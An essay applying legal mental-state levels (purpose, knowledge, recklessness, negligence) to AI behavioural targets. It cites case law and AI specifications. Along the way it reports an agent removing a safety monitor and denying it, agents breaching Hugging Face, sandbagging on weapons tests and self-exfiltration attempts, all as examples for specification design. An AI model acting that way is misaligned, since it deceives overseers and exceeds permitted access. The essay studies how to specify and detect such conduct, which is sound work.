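# Mental-State Requirements in Criminal and Tort Law as a Model for AI Targets Defined by Internal States

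## Mental states in law and in targets for AI

Criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which an injured person can sue for compensation) define many wrongs partly by the wrongdoer's state of mind. Taking an umbrella from a stand is theft if the taker knows that it belongs to someone else and means to keep it, but not if she thinks it is her own. The conduct element of a wrong, or *actus reus*, covers the act, the surrounding circumstances and any result that the rule requires. The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that the rule also requires. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both.

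Companies that build AI systems now write rules with the same structure. A developer can forbid a model to make false statements, or forbid it to state what it believes to be false. The second rule, like the law of theft, depends on an internal state that the act alone does not reveal. Courts have applied such rules for centuries without observing a state of mind directly. Some of their methods may help a developer write such a rule and judge whether a system meets it, but others depend on facts about human beings that do not hold for software.

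### One death, five levels of fault

American criminal law once used dozens of overlapping words for guilty states of mind, among them malice, wilfulness and corruption. In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed the Model Penal Code, a draft for state legislatures that more than thirty states adopted at least in part. The Code reduced the old vocabulary to four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these and requires neither a mental element nor a lack of care.

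Suppose a quarry foreman fires an explosive charge, and flying rock kills a woman on a nearby footpath. The same outward event can involve different levels of fault, depending on the foreman's mental state.

| Level of fault | The foreman's state of mind | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | He wants her dead and has waited for her to walk past. | Murder |
| Knowledge | He has nothing against her. He sees her next to the charge, is practically certain that the blast will kill her, and fires because a delay would cost him his bonus. | Murder |
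| Recklessness | He is aware that people often use the path at that hour, and fires without posting a lookout. | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | It never occurs to him that anyone might be there. A reasonable foreman would have checked the map. | Negligent homicide, a lesser crime |
| Strict liability | He has taken every reasonable precaution, and the rock flies farther than any competent engineer would have expected. | No homicide charge, but the quarry company owes compensation, because tort law treats blasting as abnormally dangerous |

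*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets the Code's definitions of the top two levels beside their counterparts in English law. Under the Code, a person acts purposely as to a result when it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly when he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. If the woman survived, a foreman who had acted with purpose would try again, while one who had acted only with knowledge would be relieved.

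Recklessness differs in kind from negligence because it requires a prosecutor to prove something about the defendant's state of mind. A reckless foreman is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. A negligent foreman is unaware of the risk, and the jury finds him guilty because he fell short of the standard of a reasonable person. Negligence is therefore listed as a mental element even though it describes a lack of awareness.

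Proof of purpose also satisfies a rule that requires only knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies one that requires only recklessness, so whoever writes a rule only has to choose the lowest state that will count. The names vary from country to country. English judges have no statutory list of this kind. They use the term oblique intent when a defendant foresees a side effect as virtually certain, and a jury may find from this that he intended it. The standard example, which Ashton takes from the Law Commission (the official body that reviews English law), is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows the passengers will die but does not need them to.

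### The same ideas in tort

Tort lawyers use much of this vocabulary to decide who pays. Battery, which is harmful or offensive contact with another person, requires intent. American courts find intent if the person either had the purpose of causing the contact or believed it was substantially certain to follow. The standard teaching case is *Garratt v. Dailey*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 1955. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a garden chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that the boy had not meant to hurt her or play a prank. The higher court sent the case back because the judge had not decided whether Brian knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The judge then found that he did know this, and Garratt won.

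In tort, recklessness mainly affects the size of the award. Courts may add punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, where the defendant acted from an evil motive or with reckless indifference to the rights of others. Most accident cases involve neither. In those cases, the claimant has to show only that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and what the defendant was thinking hardly matters.

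Criminal law and tort law thus have opposite defaults. Criminal law normally requires a mental element, and strict liability is an exception that needs a clear legislative decision. In tort, the usual test compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, and courts examine the defendant's actual thoughts only for certain wrongs and for extra damages. Both approaches have worked for a long time, so legal experience gives no general reason to think that a good rule must mention the actor's mind.

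### What an AI target is

An AI target is a statement of what an AI system is supposed to be or do. Developers use it to train the system and, later, to judge it. One long public example is the Model Spec of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the latest edition on 29 October 2026, calls the document "our public description of how we want our models to behave". OpenAI also scores its models against the Model Spec, and in March 2026 it reported overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company conceded in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition.

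A behavioural target refers only to a system's outputs and their effects. A mechanism-based target concerns what happens inside the system, such as its beliefs or goals. Real documents mix the two. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a section against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. It states that the facts in an answer "should not differ" with the way the user phrases the question. This target is behavioural, and a tester can check it by phrasing the same question in two ways and comparing the replies. The *Model Spec* also forbids the model to change its stance "solely to agree with the user", which is harder to test because it concerns the model's reason for changing. A model that drops its first answer when the user objects may have been flattering the user or responding to a sound objection, and the transcripts could be identical word for word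 in both cases.

In the same edition, OpenAI bans precise recipes for making methamphetamine "regardless of context", with no exception for informational or historical questions. This rule is the counterpart of strict liability, because a tester can establish a breach from the quantities and temperatures in an output without examining the model's reasons.

People disagree about whether a language model has beliefs or goals in the full human sense. A drafter can leave that question open as long as the words refer to something definite enough to test for. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intent and belief for this purpose.

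### Mental-state words in published targets

The practice of describing targets in mental terms predates these documents. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a short essay, *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, in which he called an AI system aligned with a human operator when it is "trying" to do what the operator wants. On this definition, an assistant that buys the wrong train ticket because it misunderstands its operator is still aligned, only not very competent. If it buys the same ticket in pursuit of some aim of its own, it is misaligned, even though the conduct element is the same in both cases.

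OpenAI's rule against lying, in the October 2025 edition, is structured like a criminal offense. By default, the model must not mislead anyone, either by making "intentionally untrue statements" or by "deliberately withholding information" that would materially change the user's understanding. The conduct element is the untrue statement or the material omission. The required circumstance is that the user reasonably expects the truth, and OpenAI notes that inventing government statistics for a satirical article is not lying when the user has no such expectation. The words "intentionally" and "deliberately" supply the mental element. Explicit instructions from a user or developer can lift the ban, much as consent can prevent a punch in a boxing match from being a battery.

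One of the worked examples shows how much depends on the adverbs. A user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model replies that it is sure she will if he is truly sorry. OpenAI marks this as a violation, explaining that the model "decides to lie to reduce the user's anxiety". Nobody could tell that from the reply alone, because a model that rated forgiveness as close to certain would have produced the same words, and its fault would be overconfidence rather than lying.

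Under another section, "No other objectives", the model must not "adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals" beyond those that its instructions entail. OpenAI's examples include revenue for the company, self-preservation, evading shutdown, gathering money or computing power, and enforcing the law on its own account. The model may consider such things where that is "strictly instrumental" to following instructions, but may never pursue them as ends. This is close to the legal idea of purpose, but purpose in law also includes the means to an end. Ashton gives the example of a 1960 English case in which a man offered a mayor a bribe to expose corruption. The court held that he had nonetheless intended to corrupt a public official. If a drafter replaced OpenAI's "ends" with the legal term, the rule would forbid a model even to keep itself running long enough to finish a user's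 job.

The edition of October 2026 replaced that text. It rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first also names a mental state, but the user's rather than the model's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions passage by passage and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". He quotes a new rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions "as real" unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. A foreman who sincerely believes an explosive charge is a dummy does not knowingly kill anyone, and without this rule a model that mistook a live system for a test environment could have the same defence against any rule that requires knowledge. The new rule fixes the assumption on which the model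 must act, so a tester does not have to prove what the model believed about the situation.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own target a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the constitution also defines some specific requirements by mental state. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. The document's absolute prohibitions apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude would be knowingly doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely that it is. This standard of fault covers knowledge and some of what counts as recklessness under the Model Penal Code. Cases of honest ignorance fall outside the prohibitions and are left to general judgment.

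### Blaming people and specifying systems

Some of these promises bind the company and not the model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI commits never to use system messages (standing instructions that the company places ahead of a conversation) to "intentionally compromise" objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. Deciding whether OpenAI had broken that promise would take an ordinary inquiry into what its employees meant to do, using evidence such as emails and witness testimony.

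Legal writing about AI and guilty minds is often about which person should answer for harm that an AI system causes. Ashton describes the hard case, in which a system learns by itself, without human instruction, to do something that would be a crime if a person did it. The system cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person, and its owner may not have intended any harm, so possibly no one is criminally responsible. A prosecutor might want to show that the algorithm intended the harm, as evidence about what its owner knew.

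Ashton separates this from the position of the algorithm's creator, who wants a system that never intends harm. The creator is writing a specification, which doesn't require the system to have legal personality. If the system falls short, the creator retrains it or delays its release, and nobody goes to prison for that failure. Only this second task concerns AI targets. The two tasks can give different results. A company may be blameless even though its model badly fails the target, and a criminal may still use a model that meets its target to commit a crime.

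### What a state is and what counts as evidence of it

*R v Moloney* illustrates a difficulty that murder trials share with mechanism-based targets, that of establishing an internal state. Alistair Moloney, a soldier on leave, killed his stepfather with a shotgun after a night of drinking. He said they had been competing to see who could load and fire faster, and that he had not aimed. Whether he was guilty of murder depended on what he had intended in the second or so before the shot. The trial judge told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see what his intent was; they had to decide from what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. The jury convicted him of murder. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, found fault with a different part of the judge's directions, on foresight, and substituted a manslaughter conviction.

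Ashton quotes the judge's remark and replies that "Algorithms can be peered into". In his view, anyone with access to a program can observe its estimate of what its action would lead to. If this were always true, much of the law of evidence would have no counterpart for machines, but Ashton himself gives an exception. Some game-playing systems learn which moves work well without predicting what a move will lead to, so they contain no forecast to inspect. Language models raise a further problem. Their developers can see every number inside them, but none is labeled "belief", and the tools researchers have built to read such states from internal activity make errors.

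Constantin reports an October 2026 incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which one of the company's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The removal and the false denial make up the conduct element. Whether the denial was a lie depends on whether the agent, when it answered, still represented the removal as something it had done, which a record of its actions cannot establish by itself.

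The definition of a mental state is separate from the evidence for it, and English law once confused the two, with bad results. In *DPP v Smith*, decided in 1960, a driver with stolen goods in his car accelerated while a policeman clung to the side, and the policeman fell into the path of another vehicle and died. The House of Lords held that a man intends whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen as the natural result of his act. The obviousness of a result is good evidence that the defendant foresaw it, because most people foresee obvious things, but the judges made it the definition of intent. A defendant who truly had not foreseen the death could no longer rely on that fact as a defence, and the boundary between murder and manslaughter blurred. Parliament reversed the rule in 1967, so juries may infer foresight from the obviousness of a result but do not have to.

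A developer can make the mistake of defining a mental state by the tool used to detect it. Suppose a team trains a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to flag statements as lies, and then writes a target that defines a lie as any statement the probe flags. The probe's false alarms then count as lies, and the lies it misses count as honest statements. If the team instead defines lying as asserting what the model believes to be false, it can still find out that the probe is wrong.

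## Choosing whether to name a mental state, and which one

Some targets do not need a mental element, and leaving it out saves a great deal of work. A test of dangerous knowledge shows how to tell whether one is needed. Suppose a new model correctly answers thirty-one of a hundred multiple-choice questions about making a biological weapon. If it knows no more than that, the developer can release it without special safeguards. But the model may know nearly all the answers and have picked wrong ones because a high score would lead the developer to restrict or retrain it, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers could be identical in both cases.

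No rule about the answers alone can separate these cases. The ignorant model would break the rule "Answer test questions correctly", although the developer was hoping it would be ignorant. "Score as high as you are able" is better, but a model that misread the answer format would break that rule too. The developer wants to forbid failing on purpose, and that rule has a mental element.

### What a mental element adds

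Lawyers have long defended mental elements as a way to tell a wrong from an innocent act that looks the same. Justice Stephen Breyer relied on this reason in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), a case about unlawful possession of a gun. He quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1881 remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". A lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same sentence. In some offences, the outward conduct is ordinary business. A trader may cancel an order a second after placing it, but in American markets it is a crime to place the order already intending to cancel it. Without the mental element, legislators would have to ban ordinary cancellations or permit the manipulation. A developer faces the same choice with sandbagging, so this reason applies fully to machines.

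A rule with a mental element can also cover failed attempts. Since the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, as Ashton notes, English courts can convict people of attempting the impossible, such as poisoning a rival with a powder that turns out to be sugar. If an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside server but gets the address wrong, it harms nothing, so a rule about results would give the developer no breach to act on until an attempt succeeded. Banning the outward steps instead could also prohibit routine backups, which also try to connect to outside servers and sometimes fail.

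Knowing an actor's state of mind helps to predict what the actor will do in unobserved situations. An assassin who misses will probably try again, but a driver who hits someone because the brakes failed will not try to hit anyone else. For a developer, this is probably the most important reason to name a mental state, because a test covers a few thousand situations and users will produce billions. A model that fails weapons questions in testing because it lacks the knowledge will also fail them after release, but a model that was sandbagging may answer them as soon as a user asks and it has nothing to gain by hiding what it knows.

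Grading blame matters less to an AI developer than to a court. Judges pass heavier sentences for murder than for manslaughter partly because they think a murderer deserves more punishment, but a developer doesn't retrain a model because it deserves to be punished. The developer still has to rank failures because they need different remedies. A model that is ignorant of a harmless subject needs more training data, while sandbagging on one test casts doubt on all of a model's other scores.

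Mental elements also protect useful conduct close to the forbidden kind. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the majority reasoned that a ban on threats can silence speech that threatens nobody, because people who are unsure where the ban begins will keep well away from it. Training can have the same effect on a model, though not through fear of prosecution. If a developer penalises every false statement, whatever the model believed, vague answers and refusals become the safest outputs. Penalising only statements that the model believes are false does not create this incentive. However, it leaves sincere errors unpenalised, so the developer also needs a separate target for accuracy.

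In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe legal intent as a tool courts use to "gate legal effect, allocate blame, and manage risk", and deny that it ever simply reported inner states. Managing risk is the function a developer needs most. Other lawyers doubt that the vocabulary fits machines at all. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee writes, "Machines and computer programs have no intent." Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that present AI agents lack the kind of intentions humans have. These lawyers are writing about liability, and a developer could agree with them and still need a word for the difference between the two answer sheets.

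To decide whether to include a mental element, the drafter can imagine learning for certain what the model believed or aimed at, and ask whether that would change the verdict, the repair, or the decision to release. A behavioural target is enough for a weapon recipe in an output, because the recipe is dangerous whatever led the model to write it, so the verdict would stay the same. With the low test score, all three would change.

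### When the reason is part of the wrong

Most of the cases so far concern what Bathaee calls effect intent, where a claimant must show that someone meant to bring about an unlawful result. He imagines a trading system whose designer tells it only to make a profit. It learns to repost news articles, some of them false, on Twitter before and after its trades, and one of the shares it trades crashes. The designer neither planned nor expected this, so no one subject to the law intended the result.

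Under what he calls basis intent, the actor's reasons for acting are part of the wrong. His example from competition law is *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. The owner of three ski mountains refused to sell lift tickets to the owner of the fourth, even at the full retail price. A company may normally refuse to deal with a competitor, but turning away full-price sales made no business sense except as a way of pushing the competitor out. The same refusal would have been lawful if the owner had had an honest commercial reason for it.

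A sincere belief can have the wrong basis. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case on what companies tell investors, the Supreme Court considered the sentence "We believe our conduct is lawful." If the company believes this but is mistaken, its statement of belief is still true. But an investor would expect the company to have asked a lawyer, so the sentence can mislead if the company never did and doesn't say so. A developer who wants a model to express confidence only when it has checked something is likewise writing a rule about the basis for a belief.

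Basis rules are hard to verify because verifying one means finding the cause of a particular decision. Bathaee describes a bank whose AI system values houses, and an investor who complains that it ignored floor area. Even if an expert can rank the system's inputs by overall importance, the ranking does not settle the complaint, since a factor that matters little on average can decide a single case. Bathaee concluded in 2018 that such claims would usually fail. Unlike the investor, a developer with access to the model can change the floor area, run the valuation again and see whether the price moves.

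Bathaee uses "gatekeeping intent" to mean a mental element that a claimant must support before the claim can proceed. His example is *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test that they failed far more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral measure does not violate the Constitution merely because it affects one race more heavily; the challenger needs evidence of a discriminatory purpose. The justices feared that without this requirement, courts would strike down many ordinary laws that burden the poor more heavily.

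Bathaee applies the case to a judge who sentences with the help of an AI system trained on past sentences. If those sentences were biased, the system can use postal codes as a proxy for race, and Black defendants will serve longer terms. The judge has no discriminatory purpose, and according to Bathaee neither does the system, so the court may dismiss a discrimination claim before any expert has examined the software.

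A developer can avoid this trap because it decides when an investigation starts. If it waited for evidence of a bad aim before examining a model's internals, it would seldom find any. An odd result, such as a score far lower in one dangerous subject than in related subjects, should be enough to start an investigation. The developer can then use the mental element to classify the incident.

### What a verifier has to find at each level

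A drafter who decides to name a mental state must also choose which level of mental state to require. Each level requires a different finding about the model, and the lower levels depend more on facts outside the model.

| Level | Finding about the inside of the model | Finding about the world outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | The model chose the act in order to bring about the result, as an end or as a means | The act took place |
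| Knowledge | The model was practically certain of the result, or aware of the fact | The act took place, and the result followed or the fact existed |
| Recklessness | The model was aware of a risk | The risk was larger than the benchmark allows, and nothing justified it |
| Negligence | None | The conduct fell short of reasonable care |
| Strict liability | None | The forbidden output or result occurred |

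A person can act with purpose even when success is unlikely. Ashton takes an example from the legal scholars Alexander and Kessler, in which an assassin fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but kills his target. He intended the death although he thought it unlikely; otherwise anyone could attempt long shots with impunity. Purpose also doesn't require pleasure in the result. A patient who has a tooth pulled aims at the extraction without enjoying it. A verifier looking for purpose therefore cannot simply search for results that a model forecast with confidence or rated as good. If an agent tries one password out of a million to get past a security barrier, its forecast of success is close to zero, and whether it acted with purpose depends on whether it made the attempt for the sake of that small chance.

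Knowing that an act will cause a result means predicting it, and English judges took decades to settle how confident that prediction must be. In *Regina v. Woollin*, decided by the House of Lords in 1998, a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. Murder in English law requires intent to kill or cause really serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that the father had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the necessary intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

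The Lords substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter. The correct direction came from *Nedrick*, a 1986 case about a fatal house fire. If the defendant's purpose was not to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find intent only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this. In an earlier arson case, *Hyam*, the three judges in the majority had given three different thresholds, from high probability down to a serious risk, and Lord Steyn said this had left the law in disarray.

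Lord Steyn openly accepted that the high threshold has a drawback. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and could escape a murder conviction. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because the terrorist could still be convicted of manslaughter and given a life sentence if the judge saw fit. A drafter who sets a high threshold for the most serious breach likewise needs a second rule with a lower threshold.

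*Woollin* left some uncertainty about whether foresight is a kind of intent or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But the Lords also told judges to replace "infer" with "find" in the jury direction, and a jury entitled to find intent does not have to do so. In 2003 the Court of Appeal treated the direction as a rule of evidence.

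The case of the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money shows that the forecast of harm must also assume that the plan works. Suppose his detonator works only half the time. When he plants the bomb, the chance that the passengers will die is about 0.5, far below virtual certainty. If the bomb goes off as he hopes, that chance is close to 1. Ashton reports a Law Commission definition that covers this case, under which a person intends a side effect if he knows it would normally occur if his plan worked. The relevant probability is P(deaths | the plan works), not P(deaths). A verifier who read only a model's overall forecast of harm would let the model adopt any deadly plan that was also unreliable.

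A father in a burning house presents the opposite problem. He throws his child from an upper window, knowing that the fall will badly injure the child and that the fire would otherwise kill the child. On the definition just given, he intends the injury. In 1990 J. C. Smith, an English criminal lawyer, proposed an exception for an actor whose purpose is to avoid the kind of result in question. A jury might reach the same verdict by declining to find intent, but an automated check applies the definition as written, so a drafter has to include the exception in the target. Suppose malware is encrypting a hospital's files and an agent disconnects the file server, certain that this will corrupt the few documents then open. The agent should pass because its purpose is to prevent the loss of files. The exception does reintroduce purpose, because someone has to confirm that the agent was trying to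 save files and was not just using that as an excuse.

### Why a ban on purpose alone is too narrow

A rule that forbids only aiming at death, or using it as a means, does not cover a bomber who needs to destroy an aircraft but does not need its passengers to die.

AI agents may often be in his position. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its bill for rented computers. The agent finds an expensive server, sees that a clinic's telephone booking line runs on it, and switches it off. The saving is the agent's end and the shutdown is its means. Losing the booking line is a side effect that the agent foresaw with near certainty but did not want. The rule "Never aim to harm a third party" would permit this. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm as a side effect more often than by aiming at it, since a system that pursues one measure of success has no automatic reason to consider its other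 effects.

He adds that oblique intent should be easier to establish than purpose, because a verifier need only show that the system foresaw the side effect and was not trying to prevent it, not what it was ultimately after. This gives developers a reason to prefer knowledge as the minimum, but they should write out "purpose or knowledge". Lawyers treat proof of purpose as satisfying a rule that requires knowledge, but a detector built to find near-certain forecasts would overlook the assassin who shoots to kill at long odds.

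### Recklessness and negligence

Suppose the agent isn't sure what the server does and thinks there is a fifteen per cent chance that something important depends on it. That estimate is the internal part of recklessness. The external part is a judgement about whether fifteen per cent was too much, which can't be settled by examining the model. That judgement depends on how much harm was possible, how urgent the task was and how easily the agent could have asked someone. Under the Model Penal Code, taking the risk is reckless only if it is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A developer could set a benchmark in advance, for example that an agent must ask before any irreversible step that it thinks has more than a one per cent chance of harming an outsider.

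Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so a rule against it also doesn't cover an agent that never considers who else uses a server. Only negligence or strict liability covers that agent.

To test for negligence, a tester compares conduct with an outside standard and can ignore the system's internals. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recommends this standard as an explicit goal for AI research. Rane discusses *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land, ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and said he would chance it. The haystack burned, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his own best judgement, but the court held him to the judgement of a prudent man. Rane also notes that the reasonable person is not the average person, since average people sometimes text while driving.

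She also cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had invented. Customers had reasonably relied on what they read, so the tribunal did not need to ask why the chatbot had produced it. For many AI failures, a developer likewise needs only a standard of care for the model's answers. Such a standard cannot distinguish the ignorant model from the sandbagging model in the weapons test, because both give the same answers.

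### Where knowledge is not enough

Drafters often write "intentionally" and assume that readers will agree on what it covers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) shows that they may not. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the major music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to share music illegally. During that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies a billion dollars.

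The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. "Mere knowledge" that they will infringe does not establish that intent. A claimant must prove that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

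Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the rule. Under older principles of tort law, she wrote, a court may treat someone who acts with substantial certainty of a result as having wanted it. A court could therefore find that a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, intentionally aided the shooting. She objected that the majority's rule lets a provider sell a connection to a customer who explains that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. She would have ruled for Cox on the narrower ground that the notices identified connections rather than people, so Cox did not know who in a household, or among the thousands of customers of a smaller provider, was breaking the law.

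Her distinction between general and specific knowledge matters for AI systems that serve many people. Suppose a model answers ten million questions about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and one asker in a hundred thousand wants to hurt someone. The expected number of such askers is a hundred, and it is virtually certain that there is at least one. The chance that any particular asker wants to hurt someone is only 0.001 per cent. A rule against "knowingly helping someone to cause harm" would forbid all of these answers if the developer counts knowledge across all conversations, but almost none if it considers each conversation separately. Most drafters will want the narrower reading, with a separate limit on total risk for subjects where a single misuse would be catastrophic.

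In battery, substantial certainty about a result is a form of intent (*Garratt v. Dailey*). In English murder cases, it permits a jury to find intent (*Woollin*), while in American copyright law, knowledge does not establish intent (*Cox*). Even within the criminal law, Lord Steyn cautioned in *Woollin*, "intent" need not always have the same meaning. Anyone who defines an AI target by intent should therefore specify whether foreseen side effects count as intended.

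### Different states for different elements

A rule can require different mental states for its different parts. Modern criminal drafters divide an offence into its elements and decide for each one which mental state, if any, the prosecutor must prove.

Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, and his university dismissed him for poor grades. He stayed in the country and later fired two guns at a shooting range. Federal law bars several groups from possessing firearms, including foreigners who are in the country unlawfully, and a separate provision punishes anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove Rehaif knew he was in the country unlawfully, and Rehaif was sentenced to eighteen months in prison.

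The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 2019, with two justices dissenting. Breyer's opinion separates four elements: the defendant's status, the possession, the firearm, and a connection to interstate commerce. "Knowingly" applies to the first three but not to the connection with commerce, which only gives Congress the power to legislate and has nothing to do with why the conduct is wrong. Status needs a mental element because possessing a gun can be entirely innocent, and only the defendant's status makes it a crime. Without that requirement, Breyer noted, the ban might apply to someone whose parents brought him into the country unlawfully as a small child and who does not know that his presence is unlawful.

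Counterman v. Colorado shows how a court chooses the mental state required for one element of an offense. According to the opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and opened a new account each time she blocked him. Some messages were banal, but in others he wished her dead. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The dispute was about the messages' threatening character, not whether he had sent them. Colorado required only that a reasonable person would see them as threats.

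The majority set aside the judgment because constitutional free-speech protection requires the speaker to have some awareness of the threat. They chose recklessness as the standard, so the prosecutor must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view the words as threatening violence. Requiring purpose would have protected lawful speakers more, but it would also have protected more people who really do terrify others. The Court demands more than recklessness for incitement to violence because incitement is closer to the political argument it most wants to protect. Sotomayor thought recklessness was enough for a stalking case like this one but too low a standard for threats in general. Two dissenters would have kept the objective test.

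A developer can use the same method. Take a rule that a medical assistant must not knowingly disclose a patient's record to someone without permission. The Model Penal Code has a convention for sentences like this, under which a single mental word applies to every material element unless the drafter plainly meant otherwise. On that reading, a model that never checked for permission has not broken the rule, because it did not know that permission was missing. A better draft would treat the elements separately:

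- Disclosure requires knowledge, so that a leak through a software fault counts as a security failure and not as a breach of this rule.
- Lack of permission requires only recklessness, so that a model which notices a doubt and goes ahead without checking is in breach.
- The patient's country, which determines which privacy regulator the company must notify, requires no mental element at all.

The verifier then needs to read the model's internal state on two points. For the third, an address is enough.

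### A disputed border in German law

German criminal law has no separate level for recklessness. *Developments in German Criminal Law* (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, 2021) explains that conduct is either intentional or negligent, and that negligence is a crime only where a statute expressly makes it one. Much therefore depends on the lowest form of intent, conditional intent or *dolus eventualis*. A person has it if he seriously considers that his act may bring about the forbidden result and resigns himself to that. If he sees the same possibility but trusts, with some reason, that the result will not occur, he is only consciously negligent. Both people are aware of the risk and would be reckless under the Model Penal Code, but German law distinguishes them by their attitude to the risk.

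One night in early 2016, two men who had met at a red light raced each other along the Kurfürstendamm, a busy shopping street in Berlin. They drove through several red lights and reached a junction at 160 to 170 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 50. One of them hit a car that had entered on green and killed its driver. In earlier, similar cases, German courts had found negligent manslaughter and passed short sentences, some suspended. In February 2017, the Berlin regional court convicted both men of murder and sentenced them to life in prison.

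Supporters of the verdict compared the race to Russian roulette. The drivers could not see whether anyone was entering the junction and could not have stopped, so they could only leave a collision to chance. Critics answered that the thrill of the race had left the drivers incapable of such thoughts, and one compared it to trying to reason in the middle of a roller-coaster loop. They also pointed out that a crash at that speed could easily have killed the drivers. Anyone who says the drivers accepted the doctor's death therefore seems committed to saying they accepted their own.

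Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, gave weight to the last argument. BGH (2018) treated a driver's recognition of the danger to himself as evidence against intent to kill, and the court sent the case back. The regional court convicted both men of murder again. On the second appeal, the BGH's *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020) recognised that a driver may accept one kind of accident while trusting that another, more dangerous to himself, will not happen. The BGH upheld the conviction of the man who hit the doctor's car but, as DW reported, sent the other man's case back for a third hearing. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint in December 2022, according to the case history in BGH (2020).

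Over nearly seven years of litigation, the courts disagreed mainly about whether the two men were resigned to a death or trusted that there would be none, and little about what the men did. A developer would have the same trouble with two models that each estimated a ten per cent risk of destroying a customer's data, if the target forbade only the one that "accepted" the loss. In 1890 the jurist Reinhard Frank proposed testing the distinction by asking whether the person would still have acted if he had been certain of the result. Nobody can rerun a street race to find out, but a developer can give a model the same task again, state that the data will certainly be lost, and see whether it goes ahead.

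Several German scholars want to replace the distinction with a level like recklessness, so that courts would not have to determine the defendant's attitude. Parliament addressed racing more directly in a new section of the criminal code, § 315d, which makes it a crime to organise or take part in an illegal race, whatever the drivers thought about the people they might kill.

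## Deciding whose mental state counts, and at what moment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of it days later from Hugging Face. Some of the agents apparently understood what they were doing at the time. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical".

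The awareness that would make a human intruder guilty therefore seems to have existed during the intrusion, but in software, which courts cannot convict. The people who could be convicted learned of the intrusion only afterwards. Before a court can apply a rule that requires knowledge to this case, the rule's drafter must decide whose knowledge counts and at what moment.

### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

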